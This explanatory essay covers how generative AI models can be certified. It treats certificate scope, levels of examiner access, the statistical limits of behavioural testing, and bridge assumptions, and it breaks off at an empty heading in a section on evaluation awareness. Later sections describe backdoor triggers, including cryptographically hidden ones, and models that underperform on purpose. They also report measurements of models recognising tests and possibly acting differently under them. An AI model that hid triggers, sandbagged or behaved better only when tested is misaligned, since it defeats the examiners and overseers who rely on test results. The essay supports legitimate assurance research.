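# Certifying AI models: behavioural testing and the verification of internal reasoning

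## What does it mean to certify a generative model?

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, service, organisation or person meets a stated requirement. People rely on it when they cannot examine the thing themselves, as most buyers of a gas boiler cannot. A generative AI model is a program that has learned from a large body of data to produce new text, images, sound or computer code on request. The most familiar kind, the large language model, produces text and powers chat services such as ChatGPT. Hospitals, banks and public offices want to use such models for work where mistakes can do serious harm, so they have reason to seek confirmation from someone other than the seller that a model is fit for it.

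People disagree about how an outsider could establish that. One way is behavioural testing, in which examiners choose inputs and judge the model only by its outputs and actions. They can also gather internal evidence: the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the values it computes while working on an input, and its training history. The evidence a certificate needs depends a good deal on what it certifies.

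### The parts of a certificate

The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines certification as attestation by a third party. Attestation means issuing a statement that someone has shown that specified requirements are met. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. A developer that vouches for its own model makes what the standard calls a declaration. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) uses much the same definition of certification for AI.

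In practice, a certificate has four parts: a claim, a scope of use, evidence, and a body that can revoke it. In a hypothetical example, a hospital installs a language model as a ward assistant that converts doses between units and releases doctors' medication orders to the pharmacy.

The certified claim must be one that an examiner could find false, such as "the assistant converts doses correctly for the drugs on this list" rather than "the assistant is safe". AI certification is weak on this point. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group found no settled answer to what certification should achieve or who should decide it, and observed that early AI standards mostly concern how an organisation makes and carries out decisions. A certificate against such a standard might give the hospital evidence that the developer's decision-making is orderly, but little evidence that the assistant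 converts doses correctly.

The scope of a certificate is harder to define for a generative model than for a boiler. The ISO/IEC standard for product certifiers, which the EU's railway agency quotes in ERA's *Scope of certification*, requires a certifier to identify the product, the certification scheme and the dated standards that apply. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the same weights can behave differently when the operator changes the standing instructions, the filters, the connected tools or the rules that route requests between models, which they call configuration drift. "Certifying a model" therefore nearly always means certifying it in a particular setting. The hospital's certificate, for example, would have to name the model version, the instructions, the connected software, the drug list and the patients.

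Ordinary product certification has never relied on tests alone. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), used in the international scheme for equipment in explosive atmospheres, lists design and documentation review, sampling, testing, inspection and audit as possible evaluation tasks. It also requires that whoever makes the final decision took no part in the evaluation, and it bars the certifier from designing the product or selling advice to the client. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A claim about next year's doses falls under validation, which establishes only that the claim is plausible on objective evidence. ISO/IEC add that the resulting statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

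A certificate stays credible over time because the certifier can withdraw it. Under the IECEx rules, the client must report product modifications without delay. If the certifier confirms a fault, it can attach conditions, narrow the scope, or suspend or withdraw the certificate. Brundage and colleagues want a quicker process for AI, because a conclusion about a constantly changing system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when one of them fails.

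### How a language model produces output

Suppose a nurse types a question about a dose. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single letters, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. According to *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), the program then uses a table of learned values to turn each number into a vector (a long list of numbers) called an embedding, and adds a code for the token's position in the text.

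The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. Each layer performs two operations. Attention brings in information from the tokens that came before; a small neural network, the MLP, then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some indices, *From Directions to Cones* (2025) gives the arithmetic for the token at position i as:

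- after attention: x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)
- after the MLP: xᵢ for the next layer = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The values of these vectors at each layer are among the model's activations. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the model computes new activations for every input. Activations also depend on context. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) gives "bank" and "spring" as examples of words whose meaning a model can resolve only from the words around them. Braun also cites work in which researchers found directions in activation space that correspond to truthfulness, refusal or sentiment. Adding a fixed vector along such a direction can change what the model writes, though Braun's thesis is largely about how unevenly this works. Activations therefore carry information about what a model is doing, but they are unlabelled,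 so researchers have to work out what they represent.

After the last layer, the program converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores z into probabilities: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Suppose only three candidates matter, "mg", "ml" and "mcg", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program draws one token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token. If "mg" is correct, drawing "mcg" makes the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. Because of this randomness, an unchanged model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so a single passed test means little. Operators can adjust how the draw works, so the scope of the certification should also include that setting.

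Many models produce written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, before they give an answer. This reasoning is sampled token by token in the same loop as the rest of the output. Each new token goes back in as input, so the reasoning can influence what follows. Activations, by contrast, stay inside the computation unless someone records them.

### What an examiner can see

Some examiners can inspect more of this machinery than others. The usual terms for these levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added a term for access to documents.

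| Access | What the examiner gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test sets; attempts to provoke failures by varying the input |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as token probabilities or some activations | Searches for failures that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | All weights and activations, and freedom to train the model further | Study of internal mechanisms; search for dormant capabilities |
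| Documentary ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, design documents, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its source in the data; choosing better tests |

Access to documentation is separate from the levels of access to the model itself. An examiner may have all of the hospital assistant's weights but know nothing about the data behind it, or may have read all the documentation without ever running the model. Examiners can also do white-box work without receiving a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" form of white-box access, in which examiners run whatever analyses they like on the developer's machines but cannot take the weights away.

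Researchers define these labels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count a model's raw written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues, writing in the same month, count it as grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, define grey-box access as access to logs, prompts and records of the model's tool use, but not to its internals. By their definition, the hospital would have grey-box access to its own assistant without seeing any activations. Readers can therefore learn very little from "grey-box" on a test report unless it comes with a list of what the examiners saw, which should mention written reasoning separately.

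Two of these groups have built graded scales. Charnock and colleagues define three levels that combine access to the model with information about it: AL1 (black-box, minimal information), AL2 (grey-box, substantial information) and AL3 (white-box, comprehensive information). They treat time separately, since examiners with only a week or two can often find only the obvious problems. Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit of a whole company deserves. Their lowest level takes a few weeks and examines one system through its ordinary programming interface. The second takes months and adds grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews. The third takes years and adds white-box access, and the fourth aims to detect deliberate deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

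### Three kinds of claim

More access is not always worth its cost, because some claims need it far more than others.

A bounded failure rate is a claim about frequency, for example that the assistant gets fewer than one conversion in 10,000 wrong on orders of the kind this hospital writes. The figure applies only to that population of orders. If the hospital moves the assistant to a children's ward, where the doses are small and the units different, the old figure no longer applies, even if the model hasn't changed.

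Showing that a model has a capability is easier. If a model writes a working cyberattack even once, that output is direct and nearly sufficient evidence that it can do so, provided that the success is well documented and the examiners have ruled out luck and a memorised answer.

It is hard to certify that a model lacks something, because the claim covers every input, including those nobody thought to try. Examples are claims that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, that it has no backdoor (a planted trigger that switches on bad behaviour), or that it has no hidden objective (an undisclosed goal that shapes its behaviour). When a search finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have missed something, which Charnock and colleagues call a false negative. This can happen because testers have too little time, a safeguard masks what the model can do, or the test questions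 fail to draw the ability out. Charnock and colleagues argue for deeper access partly because further training on chosen data can bring out latent abilities, which gives a better estimate of the most a model can do. It is less clear what would reveal a hidden objective in the same way.

Certifiers can sometimes replace an absence claim with an upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs. Instead of certifying that "the assistant never recommends a fatal dose", they might certify that "it does so less than once in a million ordinary requests". The second claim is weaker but often good enough, though a reader of the certificate may well mistake it for the first.

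### Reliability and obedience

The hospital in the invented example requires its assistant to convert doses correctly and to release an order only if the record holds a second signature.

The demand about doses is a demand for reliability, meaning a low enough failure rate over a stated range of use. It makes no difference to the patient whether the assistant does the arithmetic, recalls a table or uses a calculator, as long as its answers are right often enough on the orders the ward actually writes.

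The signature rule requires conditional obedience, meaning that the assistant must act only when the condition holds, and must do so because it has checked the condition. Suppose the second signer on this ward always fills in the pharmacy notes as well. An assistant that looks for notes and ignores signatures would release the same orders as one that reads the signature field. It could go months without an error, despite never following the rule, until somebody added notes to an unsigned order. Examiners can and should write test orders that have notes but no signature, or a signature but no notes. Whether any set of such orders could rule out every possible stand-in for the signature is as much a philosophical question as an engineering one.

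The hospital could also rewrite its rule as a reliability claim that fewer than one unsigned order in 100,000 gets through. That version may suit it better if it cares only about how often unsigned orders reach the pharmacy. If it might later have to explain to an inquest why a particular order went out, it may want the original, which includes the absence claim that nothing except a signature is enough to trigger a release. The two versions look alike on paper, so the certificate has to state which one it covers.

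The dispute over certification is largely about claims of this second sort, which concern how a model reached its outputs. Some hold that no number of passed tests can settle such claims, because different inner workings can produce the same outputs. Casper and colleagues argue the more practical point that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding rare failures and backdoors, and that audits needing close scrutiny need deeper access. Others reply that a certificate should cover the output, because that is what reaches the patient, and that demanding internal evidence is a mistake. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) supports part of their case by describing black-box results as faithful to how a system would behave in practice, but it defends black-box access only as the minimum an auditor should have. Google went further in 2021, when it was lobbying over the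 EU's draft AI Act. It maintained that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

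## What can passing tests prove about behaviour in use?

Even if everyone agreed that a certificate should cover only outputs, the examiner would have seen only those the model gave during testing, and the hospital cares about those it will give next year. How well the test outputs predict the later ones depends mostly on how the examiner chose the tests. In the easiest case, the tests are a random sample of the work itself, and arithmetic can answer the question.

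### What a clean run is worth

Say that the ward assistant gets a fraction p of its dose conversions wrong. Examiners draw n orders at random from the ward's records, and the assistant converts every one correctly. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as p grows. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have made the clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that survives is the solution of

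(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients, because a procedure with no complications so far could easily still carry a real risk. After 10,000 correct conversions, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the assistant's failure rate is below 0.03 per cent. The 95 per cent describes the method. If the true rate were exactly 0.03 per cent, about one batch of 10,000 in twenty would still contain no errors. One error in the batch would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.047 per cent.

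| Claim about the assistant | Clean tests needed (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 conversion in 10,000 is wrong | 30,000 |
| Fewer than 1 unsigned order in 100,000 gets through | 300,000 |
| Fewer than 1 ordinary request in a million leads to a fatal dose | 3 million |
| Fewer than 1 request in a billion leads to a fatal dose | 3 billion |

The rule holds only under certain conditions, which examiners of language models can easily break. One is that the tests must be independent. If examiners take 50 orders and reword each one 200 times, they have 10,000 prompts, but an assistant that mishandles one particular drug may fail on all 200 versions of an order or on none of them. The 10,000 prompts may then provide little more evidence than 50 tests, and 50 tests without a failure only put the failure rate below about 6 per cent. Rewording is still worth doing. *Bounding the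 Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that small changes in syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

The bound also holds only if the answers are marked correctly and the assistant doesn't change. If the marking program misses half of the assistant's errors, the bound doubles to 6/n. If a developer finds an error and retrains the model, the result is a new system, and the test count starts again from zero. A clean second run on the same orders mainly shows that the retraining fixed those orders.

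### Why one in a billion was out of reach

Software engineers faced this arithmetic in the early 1990s, when aircraft makers were putting computers in charge of flight controls. A common requirement for critical aircraft equipment was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. That single failure would be too little data for a good estimate.

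Butler and Finelli also considered correcting each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the trend. They applied this method to data from a real program and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the model predicted the required reliability. Waiting for the last of those bugs to appear would take about 340,000 years. Later faults are harder to find because testing tends to reveal the common ones first. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs its own long failure-free run before anyone can be confident in it.

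Redundancy is another way around the problem. If three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails once in a million runs, the chance that two fail together is about three in a trillion, provided that they fail independently. But testing may not show whether they do. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, so independence would predict a joint failure about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million, a tester could run the system for a century and most likely see no joint failure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A hospital that used a second language model to check the first would face the same difficulty, perhaps a worse one if both models had learned from much the same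 text.

Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that someone who has no prior opinion of a system and watches it run for t hours without failure should expect an even chance that it will run for another t. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify even odds on a second thousand. To get even odds on a billion hours, the observer needs either a billion failure-free hours or a strong reason, from another source, to have trusted the system before the test began. In their worked example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to end with a median of a million hours to failure essentially has to believe that figure from the start.

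Evidence other than testing could be used here, and Littlewood and Strigini consider several kinds. The most tempting for AI is a developer's record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knows nothing else, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose ten previous models were all good therefore has an expected 11/12 chance of success with the next, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that it falls short. Littlewood and Strigini reckon that adding a clean test run to a good record helps, but not dramatically.

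The million-year figures may not apply to a ward assistant. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can be tested quickly. With one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, but a language model in a hospital is much closer to the exception. Suppose the ward sends 500 orders a day and the hospital wants no more than a 10 per cent chance of any fatal error in ten years. That is about 1.8 million orders, so the error rate must be below about one in 18 million, and showing this takes about 55 million tests without a fatal error. A thousand copies of the assistant, each needing five seconds per order, could run those tests in a little over three days.

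The number of tests is no longer the main obstacle to claims of that size. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said much the same about ordinary software. Cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible, and the doubts were now about whether the test equipment and the method of marking answers could be trusted. Marking is easy for dose conversions, since a short conventional program can compute the right answer. For free-text advice to a nurse, somebody would have to judge 55 million replies. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that readers had wrongly credited them with setting a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They thought it absurd to apply one figure to every system.

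### A certificate built on sampling

Levy and Perl want to turn sampling into a certificate that a regulator could use. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require developers to show acceptable risk but set no numerical limit. In the first stage of their scheme, a public authority sets the highest failure probability it will accept and the range of input variation the system must withstand, such as glare on a camera lens. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility.

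The second stage is statistical and needs no access to the model's internals. It uses a tool called RoMA, designed for models that sort inputs into categories, and an extension called gRoMA. For a camera system that has to recognise pedestrians, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The examiner takes an image that the model classifies correctly and makes many random variations of it, none larger than the agreed limit.
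2. The model classifies each variation, and the examiner records the highest confidence it gave to any wrong category.
3. The examiner checks whether those scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and, if they do not, applies a standard transformation and checks again.
4. From the fitted curve, the examiner calculates the probability that a wrong category's score will cross a set threshold.
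5. The examiner repeats all this for a random set of correctly classified pedestrian images, averages the results and adds a margin of error. The system passes if the resulting upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the authority's limit.

The fourth step saves most of the effort. Counting failures can only bound rates down to about three divided by the number of tests. With a fitted curve, the examiner can use the tail to estimate the probability of failures far rarer than any in the sample. This estimate is reliable only if the curve has the right shape where there are no data.

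If all the steps hold, the certificate guarantees only that random variations within the agreed range will spoil the model's correct answers no more often than the stated rate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it does not cover deliberate attacks, fairness, explanations, or inputs from outside the agreed range. They also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a small region of inputs where the model fails badly, in which case the procedure certifies an unsafe system. They say less about a consequence of step 5, in which the examiner starts only from images that the model gets right. Errors the model makes in perfect conditions, such as overlooking a pedestrian, are therefore left out of the average, although the hospital would want to know about errors of that kind.

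The scheme also requires impractically large samples at the failure rates it aims for. Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic emergency brake that may fail once in a billion operating hours, though they report no measurements from one. They propose to calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average can stray from the true average. They remark that a developer can use it to work out in advance the sample size for a rate of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, but they don't give the result. The required sample size is n = ln(1/0.01) / (2t²), which comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin t of one in a billion. Testing that many would take some 73,000 years at a million images a second. A test that simply counted failures would need about 4.6 billion images, with no failures among them. A limit of one failure in a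 billion hours is stricter than one in a billion images, because a camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour.

The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from much less demanding conditions. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for researchers to calculate the exact answer, its estimates were within 1 per cent of the truth and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. On a language model reading text with random typing errors, it estimated 94.44 per cent robustness, and the true figure was 94.61 per cent. These are good results at a failure rate of about one in eighteen, but they don't show how well the curve fits at one in a billion.

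Language models raise a further problem, since their scores on text with typing errors often fail the check in step 3 even after the transformation. Levy and Perl accept that no formal certificate is then possible. They suggest redefining the variations, for instance by replacing words with others that have similar embeddings, because the scores then usually follow the curve. But a certificate for other variations, though mathematically sound, would be of limited use on the ward because nurses make typing errors.

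### When use differs from the tests

So far the tests have come from the same population as the work. Suppose instead that they come from a different one, and that there are two versions of the assistant. One is safe, and the other behaves identically except when an order contains some trigger, such as a new pharmacy template that was introduced after the tests and that only a few test orders happened to resemble. Let ε be the share of test orders that contain the trigger, δ the share of orders in use that contain it, L the extra harm the unsafe version does on a triggered order (on a scale from 0 to 1), and m the number of tests.

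In use, the average harm per order differs between the two versions by δL. During testing, the chance that all m random orders miss the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When they do, the two versions leave the same record, so the examiner has no basis for giving them different risk estimates. But no single number can be close to both true values, and it must be at least δL/2 away from one of them. Multiplying that distance by the chance of a miss gives a floor under the examiner's average error for at least one of the versions. Mathematicians usually prove such results by Le Cam's two-point method, which is often applied with a more cautious constant and then gives:

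expected error ≥ (δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

If a trigger appears in one test order in a million but in a tenth of the orders in use, with L = 1 and 100,000 tests, the second factor is about 0.905 and the expected error is at least about 0.023. The unsafe version is more alarming than that average suggests, because it fails on one order in ten in use and still has a 90 per cent chance of passing all 100,000 tests. If it passed, an examiner who applied the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.003 per cent.

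The examiner needs about ln(1/η)/ε random tests to have a chance of 1 − η or more of meeting the trigger at least once. If ε is one in a million, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3 million tests, since ln 20 is about 3, which is the rule of three again. A 99 per cent chance takes about 4.6 million.

Examiners can also choose tests they think are likely to expose problems, which helps if the trigger has a pattern that someone might guess. If the trigger inputs are scattered across the possible inputs with no pattern, like the output of a well-made scrambling function, every query has the same small chance of hitting one however the examiner chooses it, and 100,000 queries have at most a one in ten chance of finding one. Cryptography could hide a trigger even better. The model could respond to a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and no examiner with realistic computing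 power would find such a code by trying inputs. This result depends on standard but unproved assumptions in cryptography, and on the examiner being unable to run the model's internal check separately.

*Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Liu, ICML 2026) deals with situations that the tests never reach. It concerns agents, which are models that take a series of actions, each of which may depend on everything that came before. Suppose examiners always start the ward assistant afresh, while in service it accumulates months of notes about its patients, so that some histories occur only in use. Liu considers two policies, or rules that map each history to the next action. One is safe on every history, and the other matches it on every history the examiner can reach but fails on some of the rest. In testing, both produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities,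 so no amount of further testing of the same kind can distinguish them. If the dangerous histories do occur in testing, but rarely, the number of test episodes needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, in line with the calculation above.

On Liu's account, certification depends on a bridge assumption, a premise that links the histories seen in tests to those that will arise in use. Liu names three main sources for this assumption. First, the examiner can widen the tests until they include the situations that matter. For example, the hospital might run the assistant silently alongside its pharmacists for some months and compare its decisions with theirs, while patients receive only what the pharmacists approve. Second, the designers can restrict the system so that the unsafe policy isn't possible. An assistant that loses its memory after every order, for instance, can't react to a month-old history.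 The third source is trusted evidence other than behaviour, including internal evidence.

Some bridge assumptions are numerical. Suppose that no kind of order is more than k times as common in use as it was in the tests. Then the failure rate in use can't be more than k times the rate in testing, and a clean run of n tests bounds it at 3k/n. If children's orders make up 5 per cent of the tests and 20 per cent of the work, and nothing else has shifted by more, k is 4. In that case 10,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.12 per cent instead of 0.03, which is looser but still useful. With the trigger above, k is 100,000, and 100,000 clean tests give a bound of 300 per cent, which rules nothing out. The weakness of this method is that k must hold for every feature of an order that affects the model, including features nobody thought to list.

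### How far the theorems reach

Both arguments concern the worst model that the assumptions permit. They don't show that ordinary training produces such a model, or is even likely to. Similarly, a gas boiler that works perfectly until shortly after its inspection is consistent with every test the inspector ran, but nobody worries about this because physics gives no reason to expect a boiler's behaviour to depend on the date.

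The comparison is fair up to a point. Engineers trust a boiler between the pressures they tested because metal behaves continuously, and because a test at high stress covers use at lower stress. Littlewood and Strigini observe that neither reason applies to software. It fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and there is usually no single quantity that a tester can increase to make the test more demanding than use. A language model learns from examples instead of following written instructions, and may behave more smoothly than conventional code in some respects. But the finding that a small change of syntax can turn a refusal into compliance suggests that certifiers shouldn't rely on this smoothness. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models act differently under test.

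The theorem about choosing inputs cleverly is also weaker than it looks, because in the scattered-trigger construction the trigger is on average as rare in use as in testing. The guaranteed error for the same 100,000 queries is then only about two in ten million, compared with 0.023 when the trigger becomes common in use, so the large errors come from the difference between testing and use. An examiner who misses such a rare trigger has therefore missed something that will seldom matter, unless it sets off a catastrophe.

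That gap also bears on whether internal access gets round the limits of black-box testing. Suppose an examiner has a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, and the probe detects whether the trigger has taken effect. It catches 90 per cent of triggered orders and correctly passes 99 per cent of the others. If a share p of orders in use are triggered, the probe will flag a share q = 0.89p + 0.01, where 0.89 is the sum of its two accuracies minus one. The examiner measures q and solves for p. By Hoeffding's inequality, the examiner needs about 23,300 orders from real use to estimate p to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence.

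But this examiner, unlike the black-box examiner in the theorem, has been allowed to look at real use. If the black-box examiner could also do so and had a way to mark the answers, then by the same formula about 18,400 orders would be enough to estimate the failure rate equally well. Discovering that something is wrong would take far fewer. If the trigger appears in a tenth of all orders, 30 randomly chosen ones would include a failure about 96 per cent of the time. In this comparison, access to real orders provides everything the probe does, with less effort.

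If both examiners have to use test orders, the probe does not help much either. A million test orders would contain about one triggered order, and the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Its error rates are also hard to establish in advance, because measuring how many triggered orders it catches requires a supply of them. An examiner who uses the probe relies on a bridge assumption too, that it works as well in service as it did on the examples used to build it.

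A probe has an advantage where examiners can watch a system in use but cannot tell whether its answers are right, for instance because the harm appears only months later. Reading the trigger directly from the weights would be a bigger advantage, since examiners would not need to sample at all, but the theorems do not settle whether anyone can do that. They do show that a black-box examiner limited to unrepresentative tests needs a further premise, and internal evidence is one of several possible sources for it.

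### Putting the assumptions on the certificate

If every claim about future use depends on such premises, a certificate should state them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) formally defines such a certificate for systems in which several AI components work in sequence. The certificate consists of a lower bound on reliability at a stated confidence, the assumptions behind the bound, and the scope within which it holds. The scope specifies the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the components are connected, and the certificate lapses if any of these changes.

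The same work shows how much a reliability estimate can depend on one assumption. Multiplying the reliabilities of a system's stages is safe only if the stages fail independently or in some other suitable pattern. A certifier who assumes nothing about how failures combine has to add up the failure rates instead. With 20 stages, each 95 per cent reliable, multiplication gives an overall reliability of 36 per cent, while adding the failure rates gives a guaranteed minimum of zero. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* therefore proposes several tiers of certificate, so that the strength of the claim depends on what the examiners measured.

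Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. When testing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, developers reason that a model that fails a set of substitute tasks could not do the real one. For a model that already exists, this reasoning assumes that the examiners have thought of all the relevant ways the model could do harm, that a model able to do the dangerous task would also succeed at the substitute, and that the examiners have drawn out the model's best performance.

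Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify these assumptions when the concern is human misuse. Examiners can consult experts on what criminals would try, and can test a version of the model without safety training, which is easier to push to its limits than the public version. Barnett and Thiergart see no present way to justify the assumptions when the concern is a model acting on its own, because it may find methods that no human considered or may underperform on purpose.

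When developers use tests to forecast what the next model will be able to do, they rely on further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear long enough before the danger for someone to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart found no method that could establish whether there is such a gap or how long it is.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, that outside experts review the justifications, and that development of high-risk systems stop where the justifications are inadequate. The first two demands would suit any certificate. If the hospital's certificate stated that nobody had tested the assistant with children's orders, the hospital could act on that without knowing any statistics. The third is much more contentious. Barnett and Thiergart also hold that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so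 it would halt much of the work on advanced models. A regulator can accept the case for disclosure without accepting such a halt. They agree that the tests are still worth running.

### What testing does well

Much of what a hospital needs to know takes less evidence to establish. If the assistant releases a single unsigned order in any test, whether realistic, random or contrived, it does not always enforce the signature rule. Random testing also finds common faults quickly. A fault that affects 1 per cent of test orders will show up in 300 random tests about 95 per cent of the time. Examiners who suspect a particular weakness can test for it directly, which often works better than random testing because real triggers tend to have some pattern, such as a language, a date or an unusual unit, unlike the scattered ones in the theorem. However, ten failures in a hundred hand-picked orders show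 only that the assistant has a problem, not how often the ward will encounter it.

The same asymmetry helps capability claims, because one well-documented success is nearly enough to show that a model has a capability. Liu's result counts most strongly against certification by behaviour alone, but Liu still considers tests, logs and transcripts useful for debugging and for estimating risk within the population the tests represent.

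Comparing systems also takes relatively few tests. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two assistants, one of which gets 1 per cent of conversions wrong and the other 2 per cent. About 2,300 orders for each would normally be enough to tell them apart (with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level). Giving both assistants the same orders helps further, because neither can then get a harder batch by chance. The hospital could learn in an afternoon which product converts more accurately on its own orders, even if it could not show that either would go a million orders without a fatal mistake.

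## Do current models behave differently when tested?

The theorems on unseen inputs allow for a model that passes every test and fails in use, but they don't show that such a model is likely. A model could behave this way without a planted trigger if it learned to recognise tests. For example, the examiners' orders might all be for patients called "Test", with round weights and no allergies. An assistant that links these details with being graded might check the signature field more carefully on those orders than on real orders from the ward.

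Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. Recognition alone does no harm, just as a learner driver who knows that the passenger is an examiner may still drive the same way alone. To trust a test result, an evaluator needs to know how often the model recognises tests and whether it acts differently when it does. Developers publish many figures on recognition but far fewer on its effects.

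### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, reached 0.83, and the human comparison group reached 0.92. These figures are now dated, and they measure an ability that a model may not use unless asked.

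Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for unprompted suspicions that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, did this with Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend and keeps to the limits they set.

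A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and how often it appears to suspect a test depends on the method used. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. In its reasoning, the model raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing as at least part of the purpose 45 per cent of the time. An examiner who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model almost never suspected a test.

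A model might also detect a test without writing anything about it, so Anthropic examines activations as well. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, published on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with tools for reading activations goes through each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect this to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5.

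Researchers can also change a model's activations. If they find a direction in activation space that corresponds to being tested, they can weaken it and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, detecting the test had been improving its behaviour. This tests cause and effect more directly than counting how often the model appears to detect a test, although the method works better in some cases than in others.

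OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues ran simulated exercises in which GPT-6 Astra wrote, in 89 per cent of runs, that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 24 per cent of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in less than 10 per cent. Another model was in fact making up the results.

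### Noticing a test and acting on it

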